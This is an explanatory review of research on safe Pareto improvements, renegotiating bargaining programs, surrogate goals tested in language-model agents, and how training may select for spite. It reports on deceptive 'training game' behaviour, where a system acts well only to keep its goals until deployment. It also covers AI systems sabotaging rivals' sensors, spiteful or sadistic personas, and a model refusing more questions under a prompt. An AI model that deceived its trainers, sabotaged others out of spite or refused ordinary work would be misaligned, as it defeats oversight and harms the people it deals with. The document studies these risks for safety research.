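The rescaling also preserves the players' incentives. In the original game, A gains 2 units by daring instead of swerving if B swerves, and loses 10 if B dares. A should therefore dare only if it thinks the probability that B will swerve is above 5/6. In the token game, the gain is 1 and the loss is 5, so the threshold is still 5/6. A and B should therefore play as they would without the agreement, and neither has to reveal what it expects the other to do.

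The players commit to a real chance of a crash because daring would carry no risk if, after both had dared, B conceded and they shared the 8 units. But once the lottery has picked a crash, both would like to cancel it. If they expect to be able to, the threat of a crash no longer deters them from daring. They therefore need an enforcer that will carry out the crash even when both object, which is a stronger requirement than enforcing an agreement that one side wants to keep.

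### Which disputes allow a safe improvement

Without the option to concede, the highest combined payoff in Chicken is 6, and every outcome except the crash reaches it. In those outcomes, one player can gain only if the other loses, so those payoffs have to stay as they are. A rescaling that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, so the crash payoff has to stay at −9 too.

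Sauerberg and Oesterheld use this kind of argument to work out when rescaled token games can be SPIs. In the table below, "surviving" outcomes are those left after removing strictly dominated actions.

| What the players can do besides choosing actions | When an SPI exists |
|---|---|
| Destroy some of their own payoff (two players) | No surviving outcome is Pareto optimal in the full game; or exactly one surviving pair of payoffs is, it is the best surviving result for one player, and that player has another possible payoff |
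| Pay one another | No surviving outcome has the highest combined payoff in the full game; or some player gets the same amount in all those that do, this is that player's best or worst surviving result, and that player has another possible payoff |
| Sell a claim to an outside bettor | The combined payoff varies among surviving outcomes, or a removed outcome has a higher one |

Destroying payoff can help when the players cannot raise A's payoff in some outcome without also raising B's. B's gain could distort B's incentives, so B commits to destroy it. But if a two-player game has no SPI without this option, any SPI the option makes possible will benefit only one player.

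Payments can also produce improvements that benefit only one side. Suppose A gets 6 instead of 5 for daring alone, and nobody can concede. A token game with payments can raise A's crash payoff from −9 to −6, its payoff for swerving alone from 1 to 2, and its payoff when both swerve from 3 to 3.6. B's payoffs stay the same, so B has no reason to object or to take part. A can't offer B a fixed fee without making the agreement unsafe for itself, because the fee would leave A worse off whenever it would have dared alone and got 6.

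**Outside bettors.** The demand game, in which A and B each ask for 40 or 60 of the 100 units and get nothing if both ask for 60, has no SPI of the first two kinds. Two of its outcomes already divide all 100 units, and each player gets 60 in one and 40 in the other. An outside bettor makes an SPI possible:

1. A and B create a claim that pays its holder whatever their token-game outcome falls short of 100 units. It pays 20 if both demand 40, 100 if both demand 60, and nothing otherwise.
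2. They sell the claim and split the proceeds equally.
3. They play the token game. Whatever happens, they carry out a settlement worth 100 units, pay the holder, and divide the rest so that each gets what the original game would have given it.

If each player demands 60 one time in three, the claim is worth 4/9 × 20 + 1/9 × 100 = 20 units on average. If the bettor pays 20 units for it, each player gains 10 units in every outcome, and each player's average rises from 40 to 50. The payment doesn't affect the players' incentives because it is the same in every outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that, in general, if the bettor pays the claim's full expected value, the players' expected combined payoff, calculated using the bettor's probabilities, reaches the maximum available in the game.

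The scheme assumes that the players make no other commitments before the sale, that the price stays secret until they have played, and that the bettor can't influence them. The last condition would be hard to guarantee in an international dispute, because the holder of a claim that pays 100 units after a clash has a reason to provoke one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also suggest that two groups with separate disputes could swap claims, so that no outsider has to estimate what the claims are worth. Each group would still have a reason to provoke a clash in the other's dispute.

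### Tests on random games

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how often SPIs exist by generating 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions. They drew each payoff uniformly at random between 0 and 1. To measure each SPI's gain, they treated all surviving outcomes as equally likely.

| Method | Games with an SPI | Games in which only one player can gain | Average gain in combined payoff |
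|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on one outcome | 7.5% | 0% | 0.044 |
| Agreeing on one outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 0% | 0.050 |
| New instructions to delegates | 6.4% | 0% | 0.042 |
| New instructions, with payments | 12.1% | 0% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game, destroying payoff | 10.6% | 2.6% | 0.049 |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 0.151 |

Token games with payments seem to have a large advantage over the alternatives, mostly because of SPIs that benefit only one player. They let both players gain in 13.3 per cent of games, compared with 12.1 per cent for new instructions with payments. If principals make agreements only when they expect to gain, the advantage over new instructions with payments is small.

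The results also depend on which actions the players rule out. If players also reject any action that does worse than some random mixture of others, the figure rises from 46.3 to 51.6 per cent for token games with payments and from 9.0 to 13.5 per cent for plain token games.

Random payoffs are a poor model of disputes over dividing something valuable, where the parties can often reach several efficient settlements and disagree about which to choose. The rescaling methods fail in those cases without an outsider, as they do in the demand game. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the methods' relative power than about how often real opponents could use them.

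### Better than the default, but not than every alternative

All these results compare an SPI with playing the original game in the usual way. Oesterheld has pointed out that this comparison is not enough to justify choosing the SPI, a problem that DiGiovanni calls the "justification gap". An agreement can be better for everyone than the default and still be worse for one player than some third option.

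In the border dispute, A could reject the joint instructions and bind its representative to come armed and dare whatever happens. If B found out in time, B's representative would do best to swerve, and A would get 5. The theorem shows only that A does at least as well by accepting the joint instructions as by sending an ordinary armed representative, not that A does better than it would by binding its representative. B can reason the same way, which brings back the commitment race.

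Oesterheld suggests fixing the order of decisions, so that the players adopt the SPI before they consider other commitments. Another approach is to look for changes that improve on any strategy the players might use, including stubborn commitments.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, take the second approach. They study program games in which each program contains a default strategy of the player's choice. A *renegotiation program* works as follows:

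1. Read the other player's program. If it isn't a renegotiation program, run the default strategy against it.
2. If it is, work out what the two default strategies would do against each other.
3. Look up what each program proposes in place of that outcome. A proposal must be at least as good for both players.
4. If the proposals match, carry them out. Otherwise, carry out the default outcome.

The default program can make demands as uncompromising as its owner likes. In DiGiovanni's example, two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor. A demands half of the successor's values, while B demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Both programs include a proposal that, if the demands clash, each agent should try to take control without using the device. The agents make the same demands and still fight, but the fight is less destructive.

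Making this change to both programs is an SPI by construction, but that doesn't show that each player would choose it. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to do worse by adding renegotiation to its default strategy, provided the player is certain that nobody will punish it for doing so. The player gets what its default would have got if the other program doesn't make a matching proposal, and at least as much if it does. The result holds even when the players have inaccurate beliefs about each other, so it covers the miscoordination that leads to clashes. Because it shows only that renegotiation is no worse, they also assume that players choose renegotiation when they are indifferent.

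### Softer failures and harder demands

This proof compares programs with the same default strategy, but a player that expects a clash to be less damaging may choose a more aggressive default. In the demand game, suppose A and B can limit a clash so that each gets 20 units instead of nothing. If B demands 40 with probability p, A's expected payoff from demanding 60 is now 60p + 20(1 − p). This is more than the 40 units A would get by asking for less whenever p is above 1/2. Without the limit, p would have to be above 2/3.

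If A and B each put p at 70 per cent, they would both have demanded 60 anyway, and the softer clash gives each of them 20 units instead of nothing. But if they put p at 60 per cent, each would have demanded 40 and received it. The softer clash leads both to demand 60 instead, so each gets 20 units rather than 40.

The next table shows what happens if their beliefs about each other are accurate and they follow the same strategy:

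| Each side's payoff from a clash | A demands 60 if p is above | Chance of a clash | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 11% | 40 |
| 20 | 1/2 | 25% | 40 |
| 40 | 0 | 100% | 40 |

In this equilibrium, the extra clashes cancel the whole benefit of making each clash less harmful. Economists call this kind of problem *moral hazard*, as when insured people take more risks. The players gain only if they demand no more than they would have if clashes had stayed as harmful as before.

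DiGiovanni describes two ways to define this requirement. An agent is *participation-independent* if it makes the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI. It is *foreknowledge-independent* if it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would not take part.

An agent can satisfy the first condition and violate the second. Suppose A puts p at 60 per cent, expects B to accept the softer clash, and writes a program that demands 60 from everyone. A's demand doesn't depend on whether B takes part, so A is participation-independent. But if A had known that B would refuse, it would have demanded only 40. If B does refuse and demands 60, they clash and get nothing because of an SPI they never used.

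Participation independence ensures that B doesn't weaken its bargaining position by accepting an SPI with A. It is also easier to check than foreknowledge independence, because B can read in A's program how A treats those who refuse. Foreknowledge independence depends on what A's designer would have written with different expectations, which the code doesn't show. The designer's expectations can also affect decisions beyond that program. Oesterheld worries about a principal that plans to use surrogate goals in twenty years and meanwhile makes many other decisions differently, such as how to train its AI systems. DiGiovanni leaves open whether an SPI needs foreknowledge independence, the stricter condition.

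Another worry is that B will refuse to take part and demand more because it knows that A is the kind of agent that uses SPIs. DiGiovanni answers that A can offer the softer outcome only to agents that don't do this. B would then lose the offer by demanding more, which removes its reason to do so. But this assumes that B bases its demands on the details of A's program. If B fears that looking closely will expose it to exploitation, it may use a crude rule, such as demanding more from every agent that uses SPIs, regardless of the conditions they set.

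### Choosing among safe improvements

Even if both sides want an SPI, they may want different ones. In Chicken with the option to concede, the players could add 2 units to all of A's payoffs and leave B's alone, or do the reverse. Both changes are safe, and so is replacing every payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5. If each player insists on the change that raises only their own payoffs, they have to play the original game. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem*.

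The random games give some idea of how common such disagreements are. When the players gave their delegates new instructions but made no payments, they favoured the same SPI in nearly all the games that had one. When they used token games and payments, they favoured different SPIs in almost two-thirds of the games in which both could gain. Payments create more SPIs, but they also give the players more ways to divide the gains.

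DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve the problem by letting each program accept a set of outcomes instead of a single one. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. If they don't overlap, the players get the default outcome. A player's set can depend on the other player's program. Otherwise, a player who added a modest outcome to reach agreement with stubborn opponents could end up with it even against an opponent that would have accepted one better for that player.

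They argue that a player can safely add outcomes to its set if they raise the other side's payoff to exactly the least it could get from any efficient settlement. This is what the other side would get by conceding fully, which is 40 units in the demand game. If the default is a clash that leaves both with nothing, A can accept any improvement that gives B exactly 40 and A at least 40, and B can do the same with the roles reversed. The two sets overlap where each gets 40.

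If both players extend their sets in this way, each gets at least as much as it would by conceding fully. They don't have to agree on a particular SPI beforehand. Yudkowsky's 2013 procedure gives the same guarantee if everyone uses it. DiGiovanni and colleagues go further by proving that each player weakly prefers to extend its set, as long as that player is certain the other will not respond with a less favourable set.

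The guarantee is most valuable when failed bargaining would be far worse than surrender. Macé and colleagues (2024), in *Individually Incentivized Safe Pareto Improvements in Open-Source Bargaining*, give the example of mutually assured destruction, where each side would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated. The guarantee is useless in the original dispute over 100 units if the parties can choose any split, because a side that concedes fully gets nothing, while a fight is worth 45 to A and 25 to B.

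DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that several rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily help much. If each side expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round, each makes only tiny concessions. Both sides' payoffs then improve in every round but end up barely above the guaranteed minimum.

Finnveden objected to the assumption that nobody will respond with a less favourable set. In the published version, a player offers the fallback to any opponent that uses this type of program. An opponent that already has the fallback loses little by bargaining harder. This incentive can be strong. In the demand game, once a clash is worth 40, B does better to demand 60 if there is any chance that A will demand 40. The objection makes the assumption much less plausible, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which takes the assumption as given.

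The proposed repair is to offer the fallback only if the other side doesn't narrow its own set in response. DiGiovanni agrees that the algorithm needs reworking and finds the repair promising, but has not yet confirmed that it works formally.

The theorem also assumes that the players know all the payoffs, submit their programs independently, and can verify how each program would have responded to other programs. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument still holds if one player commits first, though this needs checking. If the players have private information, a first mover's offer to renegotiate could reveal something about its position.

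Verifying how an agent would have behaved in other circumstances may be the hardest of these requirements to meet for a large neural network. DiGiovanni is therefore investigating whether A could instead hand all its bargaining to an agent with a surrogate goal. B might then only have to check which goal A's agent has, not what it would have demanded if B had refused to take part.

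## Surrogate goals in language-model agents

A principal gives its agent a *surrogate goal* so that others will threaten something harmless instead of something the principal values. Suppose a business is running a campaign, and a rival threatens to spend $100 on hostile advertising unless the business stops. The business could make its AI agent care just as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 of the rival's own money. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, the business is unharmed.

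Suppose also that stopping the campaign costs the business $300 and is worth $300 to the rival, and that the adverts would do $1,000 of damage. The agent gives in 80 per cent of the time, and the rival always carries out its threat when the agent refuses.

| The rival threatens to | Rival's average | Business's average |
|---|---|---|
| Spend $100 on hostile adverts | $220 | −$440 |
| Burn $100 | $220 | −$240 |

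The surrogate goal saves the business $200 on average and costs the rival nothing. It doesn't stop extortion, which still costs the business $240.

*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) was the first published account of Oesterheld's idea. In its example, Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she pays him. Alice therefore comes to care intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across ever exists, and Bob threatens to make one instead. People can't easily change what they care about in this way, so Baumann thought the method more realistic for advanced AI systems.

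### What has to hold

The method depends on four conditions:

1. The agent is as likely to give in to the surrogate threat as to the original one.
2. Carrying out either threat costs the threatener about the same.
3. The threatener believes that the agent has the surrogate goal.
4. The agent doesn't pursue the surrogate goal when nobody is threatening it.

If the agent gave in to threats of burning money less often than to threats of adverts, the rival would go back to threatening adverts. If it gave in more often, the rival would gain leverage and could demand more.

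The cost of carrying out a threat matters for a similar reason. Baumann calls a surrogate goal *threatener-neutral* if it leaves threats exactly as attractive as they were. A goal that makes threats more attractive invites extortion. One that makes them less attractive could lead threateners to punish the target for adopting it by attacking what it really values. Neutrality is hard to maintain because costs change over time and differ between threateners. New mining technology could make platinum spheres cheap, and a central bank can burn banknotes at almost no cost because it can print more. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate goal similar enough to the original that the costs of carrying out threats against each rise and fall together.

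A surrogate goal is harder to make credible once an agent has adopted it, because the agent then has a reason to hide it. Alice would rather Bob didn't know she cares about the sphere, since he could use it to threaten her. Announcing the change before making it is therefore easier. If Bob thinks the announcement is a trick, he threatens Alice's life as he would have done anyway, so she is no worse off.

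An agent could avoid pursuing the surrogate goal elsewhere if the goal concerned something very rare, like the sphere. It could also care about burning money only when someone burns it to carry out a threat, but it would then need to distinguish threats from ordinary offers to trade, which Baumann thinks is difficult. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* also points out that this restraint makes the goal less credible. Observers often infer what an agent values from what it does, so they get no such evidence from an agent that never spends anything on its surrogate goal, but spending on the goal wastes the principal's resources. Baumann's preferred solution is to build AI systems whose goals others can inspect directly.

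Finally, the agent has to keep the surrogate goal. Yudkowsky, who considered a similar idea independently, objected that such an agent would want to change its goals again. Once Alice truly dreads the platinum sphere, she has the same reason to protect that goal with another surrogate goal, or to stop caring about the sphere. Baumann answers that she could also commit to not changing her values again, but he admits that a blanket ban might prevent changes she would later have good reason to make.

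### Concession equivalence

An agent only needs to respond to threats as though it had a new goal. DiGiovanni calls this property *concession equivalence*. A target's policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the target is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible original threat that would be α times as bad for the threatener to carry out.

If α is exactly 1, the rival has no reason to prefer burning money to advertising. A ratio slightly above 1 makes burning the better choice. A larger ratio can compensate the rival for the risk that the surrogate goal is a sham. Suppose the rival thinks there is some chance that the agent will simply ignore threats to burn money. The table shows how cheap the surrogate threat must then be to compete with a threat of $100 in adverts:

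| Chance that the goal is a sham | The agent must treat a $100 campaign like burning at most | Cost ratio α |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | just under $100 | just over 1 |
| 2% | $70 | 1.4 |
| 5% | $33 | 3 |

Above about 8 per cent, no ratio is enough if the agent still gives in 80 per cent of the time, because the rival would average less than $220 even if burning money cost it nothing. Compensation can therefore offset small doubts, but it can't replace a reliable way to show the rival what the agent will do.

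A high ratio also encourages threats that nobody would otherwise make. Suppose another rival wants a concession worth only $20 to it, and the agent would again give in 80 per cent of the time. A threat of adverts would lose this rival $4 on average, so it would not make one. But if threatening to burn $33 worked as well, the rival would gain about $9 on average.

Private information creates the same trade-off. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models the case in which only the threatener knows how much it would lose by carrying out each threat, for instance through damage to its reputation or reactions from third parties. Suppose the adverts would also bring the first rival $40 of new business. Running them would then cost it a net $60, so it would rather threaten adverts than threaten to burn $100. The agent could offer a discount large enough to change this, but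 it can't tell which rivals need one, so it would have to offer the discount to all of them. Baumann notes that without private information an infinitesimal discount would be enough.

Timing also matters, because making conflict less harmful can encourage more aggressive demands. An agent that already has the surrogate goal cares about the threats its demands might provoke, but a business that sets the demands before the agent adopts the goal does not. DiGiovanni therefore thinks surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments.

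### Four ways to build the agent

In April 2026, a team that included Oesterheld published what appear to be the first experiments with surrogate goals in language models. The team tried four methods of making models respond to threats of burning money exactly as they already responded to ordinary threats.

**Prompting.** The simplest method is to put a page of instructions before the task. The instructions tell the model to respond to someone burning $1,000 of their own money to coerce the user as it would to someone spending $1,000 on harming the user, and to behave normally otherwise. About two dozen short examples show which statements count as threats to burn money. The team tested the prompt with and without letting the model write out its reasoning before it answered.

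**Fine-tuning.** The team trained GPT-3.5 on example responses to threats to burn money. Two versions reused responses to the matching ordinary threats, one from GPT-3.5 itself and the other from the stronger GPT-4. In a third version, GPT-4 responded to the threats to burn money directly, after reading the surrogate-goal instructions from the prompting method. When GPT-4 gave in more or less often than the original GPT-3.5, the team discarded some of its responses to match GPT-3.5's rate. The training data also included ordinary threats, so that the model would keep responding to them as before, and pointless threats, so that it would learn to ignore them.

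**Three steps.** This method leaves the model unchanged and adds software around it, often called *scaffolding*:

1. The model checks whether the text contains a threat by someone to burn their own banknotes.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the text in a separate session, replacing the burning with an ordinary threat that would cost the threatener the same amount.
3. In a third session, the model decides how to respond to the rewritten text, with no sign that anyone has changed it.

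In one example, a bestselling author threatens to burn $500,000 unless a publisher adds $300,000 to the promotion budget. In the rewritten version, the author threatens to leave the publisher, which would cost the author the same $500,000. If the first step finds no threat to burn money, the original text goes straight to the last step, so the model should behave as it always does.

**Three steps with a trained translator** uses a copy of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to do the rewriting, instead of a long prompt with worked examples.

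### How the team measured success

The team used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios and corrected most of them by hand. In one, a fraudulent directory company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing. Each scenario has three versions: an ordinary threat, a threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as one to spend the same sum on baking pineapple pizzas.

The models' default behaviour was a poor basis for the experiments. Some models tended never to give in, so responding to both kinds of threat in the same way would have been trivial for them. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The team therefore told the models to resist empty or silly threats and to give in to severe, credible ones. The experiments show whether a method can transfer a given pattern of responses to a new kind of threat, but they don't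 show that the pattern is sensible.

For each scenario, the team compared how often the original model gave in to the ordinary threat with how often the modified model gave in to the threat to burn money. They then averaged the squared differences across scenarios. Rates of 40 and 50 per cent, for example, give a squared difference of 0.01. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about 3 percentage points.

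With 20 responses to each threat, chance alone can produce a large gap. If x and y are the observed rates and n is the number of responses behind each, the team's corrected estimate is

(x − y)² − x(1 − x)/(n − 1) − y(1 − y)/(n − 1).

Suppose a model gives in to one threat 8 times out of 20 and to the other 11 times out of 20. The squared difference is 0.0225, but the correction is about 0.0257, so the estimate is slightly below zero. So a gap of 15 percentage points in one scenario is no evidence that the model treats the two threats differently, although similar gaps in many scenarios could be.

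The team also tested whether a model with the surrogate goal would start protecting banknotes when nobody was threatening anyone. They generated 1,216 scenarios, 266 in which someone planned to burn money and 950 in which it might burn by accident. Many of the deliberate cases involved performance art. An agent with a badly implemented surrogate goal might waste its principal's resources campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes to protest against capitalism.

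### What worked

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, and the three-step method came close. The plain prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects:

| Method | Match between the two kinds of threat | Typical change when no threat was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, without written reasoning | Poor | Over 10% |
| Prompt, with written reasoning | Poor | Just over 5% |
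| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | 1–5%, depending on the model |

The percentages are square roots of average squared differences, so a few large changes can raise them considerably. The scenarios are also mostly ones that an ordinary business agent would rarely face, and a 9 per cent change in them might do its principal very little harm.

Fine-tuning and the three-step method left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged and did not make the models more likely to give in to pointless threats. The plain prompt changed responses to ordinary threats and had inconsistent effects on responses to pointless ones. It also reduced some models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Claude 3 Opus scored much lower, mainly because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores did not fall. The other methods had little or no effect on these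 scores or on tests of truthfulness and stated opinions.

The gap between the two best methods is narrow partly because they were compared on different models. The team fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and that model often refused to rewrite threats in the standard three-step method, leaving usable results for just 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 also worked better with its own responses than with GPT-4's. A developer might therefore do better to train an agent on its own responses than on a stronger model's.

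The models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes when spotting and rewriting threats, but the contrast between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, which were about equally capable, suggests that general ability is a poor predictor of the side effects. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists no replication on newer models and says that very limited capacity is holding back its work on safe Pareto improvements. The Center's first new tests instead look for behaviour and reasoning that could rule out such improvements (DiGiovanni, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, 2026).

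### From fixed scenarios to real opponents

The text of the threat was fixed in advance in all 101 scenarios. No opponent chose between burning money and doing real harm, so the experiments test how the agent responds to threats but not whether threateners would agree to burn money instead. No opponent tried to exploit the method either. A rival facing the three-step agent might describe something terrible it could supposedly do for $100, hoping that the model would include this in the rewritten threat. It might also burn counterfeit notes. An agent that can't detect such tricks would give in to threats that cost almost nothing to make.

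A real rival would also need proof that the agent has the surrogate goal. With the three-step method, the relevant behaviour comes from the scaffolding, so the rival would have to inspect both the scaffolding and the model, and make sure that the principal couldn't switch the scaffolding off before the negotiation. The method's main advantage is that the agent behaves normally unless someone threatens to burn money, but this also gives outsiders little other evidence of a surrogate goal.

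Longer negotiations would make it harder even to define the right response. The models only had to choose between giving in and refusing, but a business facing hostile adverts could also run favourable ones to limit the damage. There is no obvious equivalent when the threat is to burn money. In another of the team's examples, an ordinary threat would draw in a third party whom burning money would not affect.

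The problem is harder when several agents have surrogate goals. In Baumann's example, Alice's relatives also want her to live. If each of them adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat to create Alice's sphere puts pressure only on her, so Bob may prefer to threaten her life, which puts pressure on the whole family. If people whose values are only partly similar share one surrogate goal, some of them may lose resources to threats that would not otherwise have affected them. Ideally, Baumann argues, people with similar goals would adopt similar surrogate goals, and people with different goals would adopt different ones. But everyone would have to agree on how to assign the surrogate goals, and some might gain by choosing another one.

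Some threats will still target what the principal values. Bob could threaten to kill Alice *and* create the sphere to make the largest possible threat. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal with no upper limit, such as caring more about larger spheres, so that Bob can make a bigger threat without threatening Alice's life. The agent in the advertising example has this kind of goal, since the rival can always threaten to burn more. But the goal gives little protection against a rival that profits from the adverts, and none against one that wants to hurt the business for its own sake.

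## Preferences for conflict and how training selects them

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* calls an agent *spiteful* if, under at least some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. It may be spiteful toward everyone, toward members of some group, or only toward those who have wronged it. An agent that punishes cheaters only to deter them isn't spiteful in this sense, even if it does the same damage.

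### How spite narrows the range

A simple model has agent 1 maximise r₁ − αr₂, where r₁ is its own payoff, r₂ is the other side's, and α is the strength of its spite. In the dispute over 100 units, a fight leaves A with 45 and B with 25, so a spiteful A values it at 45 − 25α. A values a share of x at x − α(100 − x), and therefore accepts x only if it is at least

(45 + 75α) / (1 + α).

With α at 0.5, A's minimum rises from 45 to 55, because B's losses in a fight now partly compensate A for its own. If B has spite of strength β, the length of the bargaining range is

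30 × (1 − αβ) / [(1 + α)(1 + β)].

| Preferences | Settlements both prefer to fighting (A's share) |
|---|---|
| Both selfish | 45 to 75 |
| Only A spiteful, α = 0.5 | 55 to 75 |
| Both spiteful, α = β = 0.5 | 55 to 65 |
| Both spiteful, α = β = 1 | 60 only |
| Both selfish but drawn to risk, valuing a share s at s^1.5 | about 59 to 60 |

If B is selfish, some bargaining range remains however spiteful A is, though A's minimum approaches 75, the most that B will concede. Peace is therefore possible as long as one side has no spite, but it is not necessarily likely. In the earlier case, B's cost of fighting was either 5 or 25 and A made one final demand. A selfish A risked demanding 85 only if it thought the high cost was more than 50 per cent likely. Spite lowers this threshold to 1/(2 + α), or 40 per cent when α is 0.5. If the high cost is 45 per cent likely, a selfish A demands 65 and B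 accepts, while an A with that much spite demands 85 and B fights 55 per cent of the time.

A slightly stronger taste for risk than the one in the table eliminates the range. Unforgiving agents are dangerous because, as Clifton notes, two of them that favour different settlements behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit. Advice to be cautious about commitments would therefore do little to help them. The Center on Long-Term Risk also considers excessive concern for honour or status suspect, and warns that spite could also stop aligned AIs from forming alliances to deter misaligned ones.

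### How training can favour spite

Suppose two AI systems guard a vault and report to human overseers on whether its contents are safe, a case based on one that Clifton and colleagues describe. Each system scores 10 points by doing its job. Each can also jam the other's sensors, which costs the jammer 2 points and the other system 5:

| | System 2 only works | System 2 also jams |
|---|---|---|
| **System 1 only works** | 10, 10 | 5, 8 |
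| **System 1 also jams** | 8, 5 | 3, 3 |

If the overseers reward each system for its own score, a system always loses 2 points by jamming, so neither does it. If they keep whichever system scores higher, jamming turns a tie into a win, and both systems end up with 3 points instead of 10. A system that maximises r₁ − αr₂ jams whenever 5α is more than 2, so keeping the higher scorer selects for systems with α above 0.4.

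The pressure weakens in larger groups. If the overseers compare each score with the average of the others, an agent that gives up 2 points to lower one of three rivals' scores by 5 reduces that average by only 1.7, so its relative score falls. Evolutionary theorists have studied how selection can favour spite since Hamilton's work in 1970. Clifton cites that work as a precedent for what might happen in AI training.

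*Breaking the Impasse* (2026) trains language agents in zero-sum conversations, where one side's reward is always the negative of the other's. Since r₂ equals −r₁, the spiteful objective r₁ − αr₂ is equal to (1 + α)r₁, and a spiteful agent behaves like a selfish one. Such training therefore can't favour or discourage spite relative to selfishness. The vault contest is more worrying because it selects against systems that care only about their own scores.

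Developers also have reasons to keep zero-sum games in training. *SPIRAL* (2025) found that language models became better at reasoning in general after playing these games against copies of themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests replacing the games with tasks that teach the same skills, except where a safety method depends on competition.

Spite can also raise an agent's own score in bargaining. Suppose A and B know each other's preferences and settle in the middle of their bargaining range. If both are selfish, A gets 60. If A's spite is 0.5 and B is selfish, the midpoint moves and A gets 65, a gain of 5 units without a fight. Economists including Bolle and Possajennikov (both in 2000) analysed this kind of selection, in which agents rationally pursue their preferences but evolution acts on their material payoffs. It can favour spite in games like Chicken, where a player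 gains less from pushing harder when its opponent pushes harder.

This mechanism works only if other agents can observe the spite. The Center cites a 2007 result by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya that selection doesn't favour preferences about other agents' payoffs when those preferences are unobservable. Inspection tools that reduce conflict caused by private information could therefore make spite more advantageous.

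An AI that learns from human negotiators can mistake their errors for spite. Suppose B's human negotiator refuses 30 units and starts a fight worth only 25. If the AI assumes that the negotiator judged the odds correctly, it will infer spite of more than 0.2. But if the negotiator wrongly put B's chance of winning at 0.5 instead of 0.4, the fight looked worth 35, and a selfish person would have refused too. In that case, B's principal would want the AI to correct the misjudgement rather than learn to be spiteful.

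People sometimes want revenge for its own sake. According to a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues, quoted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, people choosing a punishment care more about whether it fits the offence than whether it prevents future harm. In experiments, people also take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. An AI that imitates people faithfully would learn to do the same.

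Training can also leave excessive punishments uncorrected. If agents learn to cooperate under the threat of endless retaliation, nobody defects, so the retaliation never happens and training never penalises it. The retaliation starts only later, when a new counterpart makes an honest mistake.

### Whether this could help if alignment fails

The overseers of the vault systems want truthful reports, but the systems might instead come to care about the overseers' approval or a reassuring camera picture, and the overseers may be unable to predict which. They can still predict that a contest will teach each system to obstruct whatever the other is pursuing. Clifton and colleagues conclude that ending the contest removes a pressure towards spite whether or not the systems turn out truthful. They compare this to human evolution, where an observer might not have foreseen what people would value but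 could have guessed that they would sometimes want to help or harm one another.

The timing matters because a misaligned system might come to understand its training well enough to "play the training game", which means behaving well only so that it can pursue its own goals after deployment. Rewards would then have much less influence on what it wants. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes one way in which earlier training could still shape the result:

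1. Early training gives the system a loose collection of motives that help it earn rewards.
2. Some of these motives settle into a coherent goal.
3. The system works out that high rewards will help it reach deployment with that goal intact.

To reduce spite in such a system, developers would have to predict which motives their training will produce and how those motives will affect the final goal. The Center focuses on preferences because agents tend to protect them, so an early improvement might last.

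The step from early motives to a final goal is the weakest part of this argument. The Center acknowledges that critics such as Nate Soares consider this step highly unpredictable, but thinks the debate is too undeveloped to settle the question. The Center would give up on this approach if, for example, training that clearly produced motives to harm others never led to goals that included harming them.

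Early motives might also have little lasting influence. The outcome would then depend mainly on the training objective and on what neural networks learn most easily. A less competitive objective could still help, but only if networks don't naturally tend towards deception and if they apply the objective as intended in new situations.

Even if a system became spiteful, it might want to harm only the rival it trained with. Clifton and colleagues think spite is more likely to extend to strangers if a system competes in many different environments, because "work out what my opponent wants and prevent it" is then a simpler rule than a separate target for each opponent. This is plausible, but it is based on an argument about simplicity rather than on experiments.

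Researchers at the Center have tested whether reinforcement learning on games with a fixed total payoff makes models spiteful in other settings, but they had not published the results by the end of 2025. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave £74,344 to a project there studying whether models are more likely to acquire a goal, such as spite, if their training data contain more behaviour consistent with it.

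### Malicious traits in language models

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* describes a shift from measuring dangerous traits to understanding how they emerge. It covers spite, sadism and punitiveness, including cases where an AI might cause suffering without any conflict. On this view, a misaligned AI that was indifferent to people would be much better than a malicious one.

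The agenda's central concept is the *persona*, a set of traits that tend to occur together in a model's training text. Training a model to show one of these traits may bring out the others. *What is malevolence?* reports that most "dark" traits, including spitefulness, vengefulness and sadism, are positively correlated in people. If language models have learned the same pattern, training that makes a model vengeful could make it cruel in other ways.

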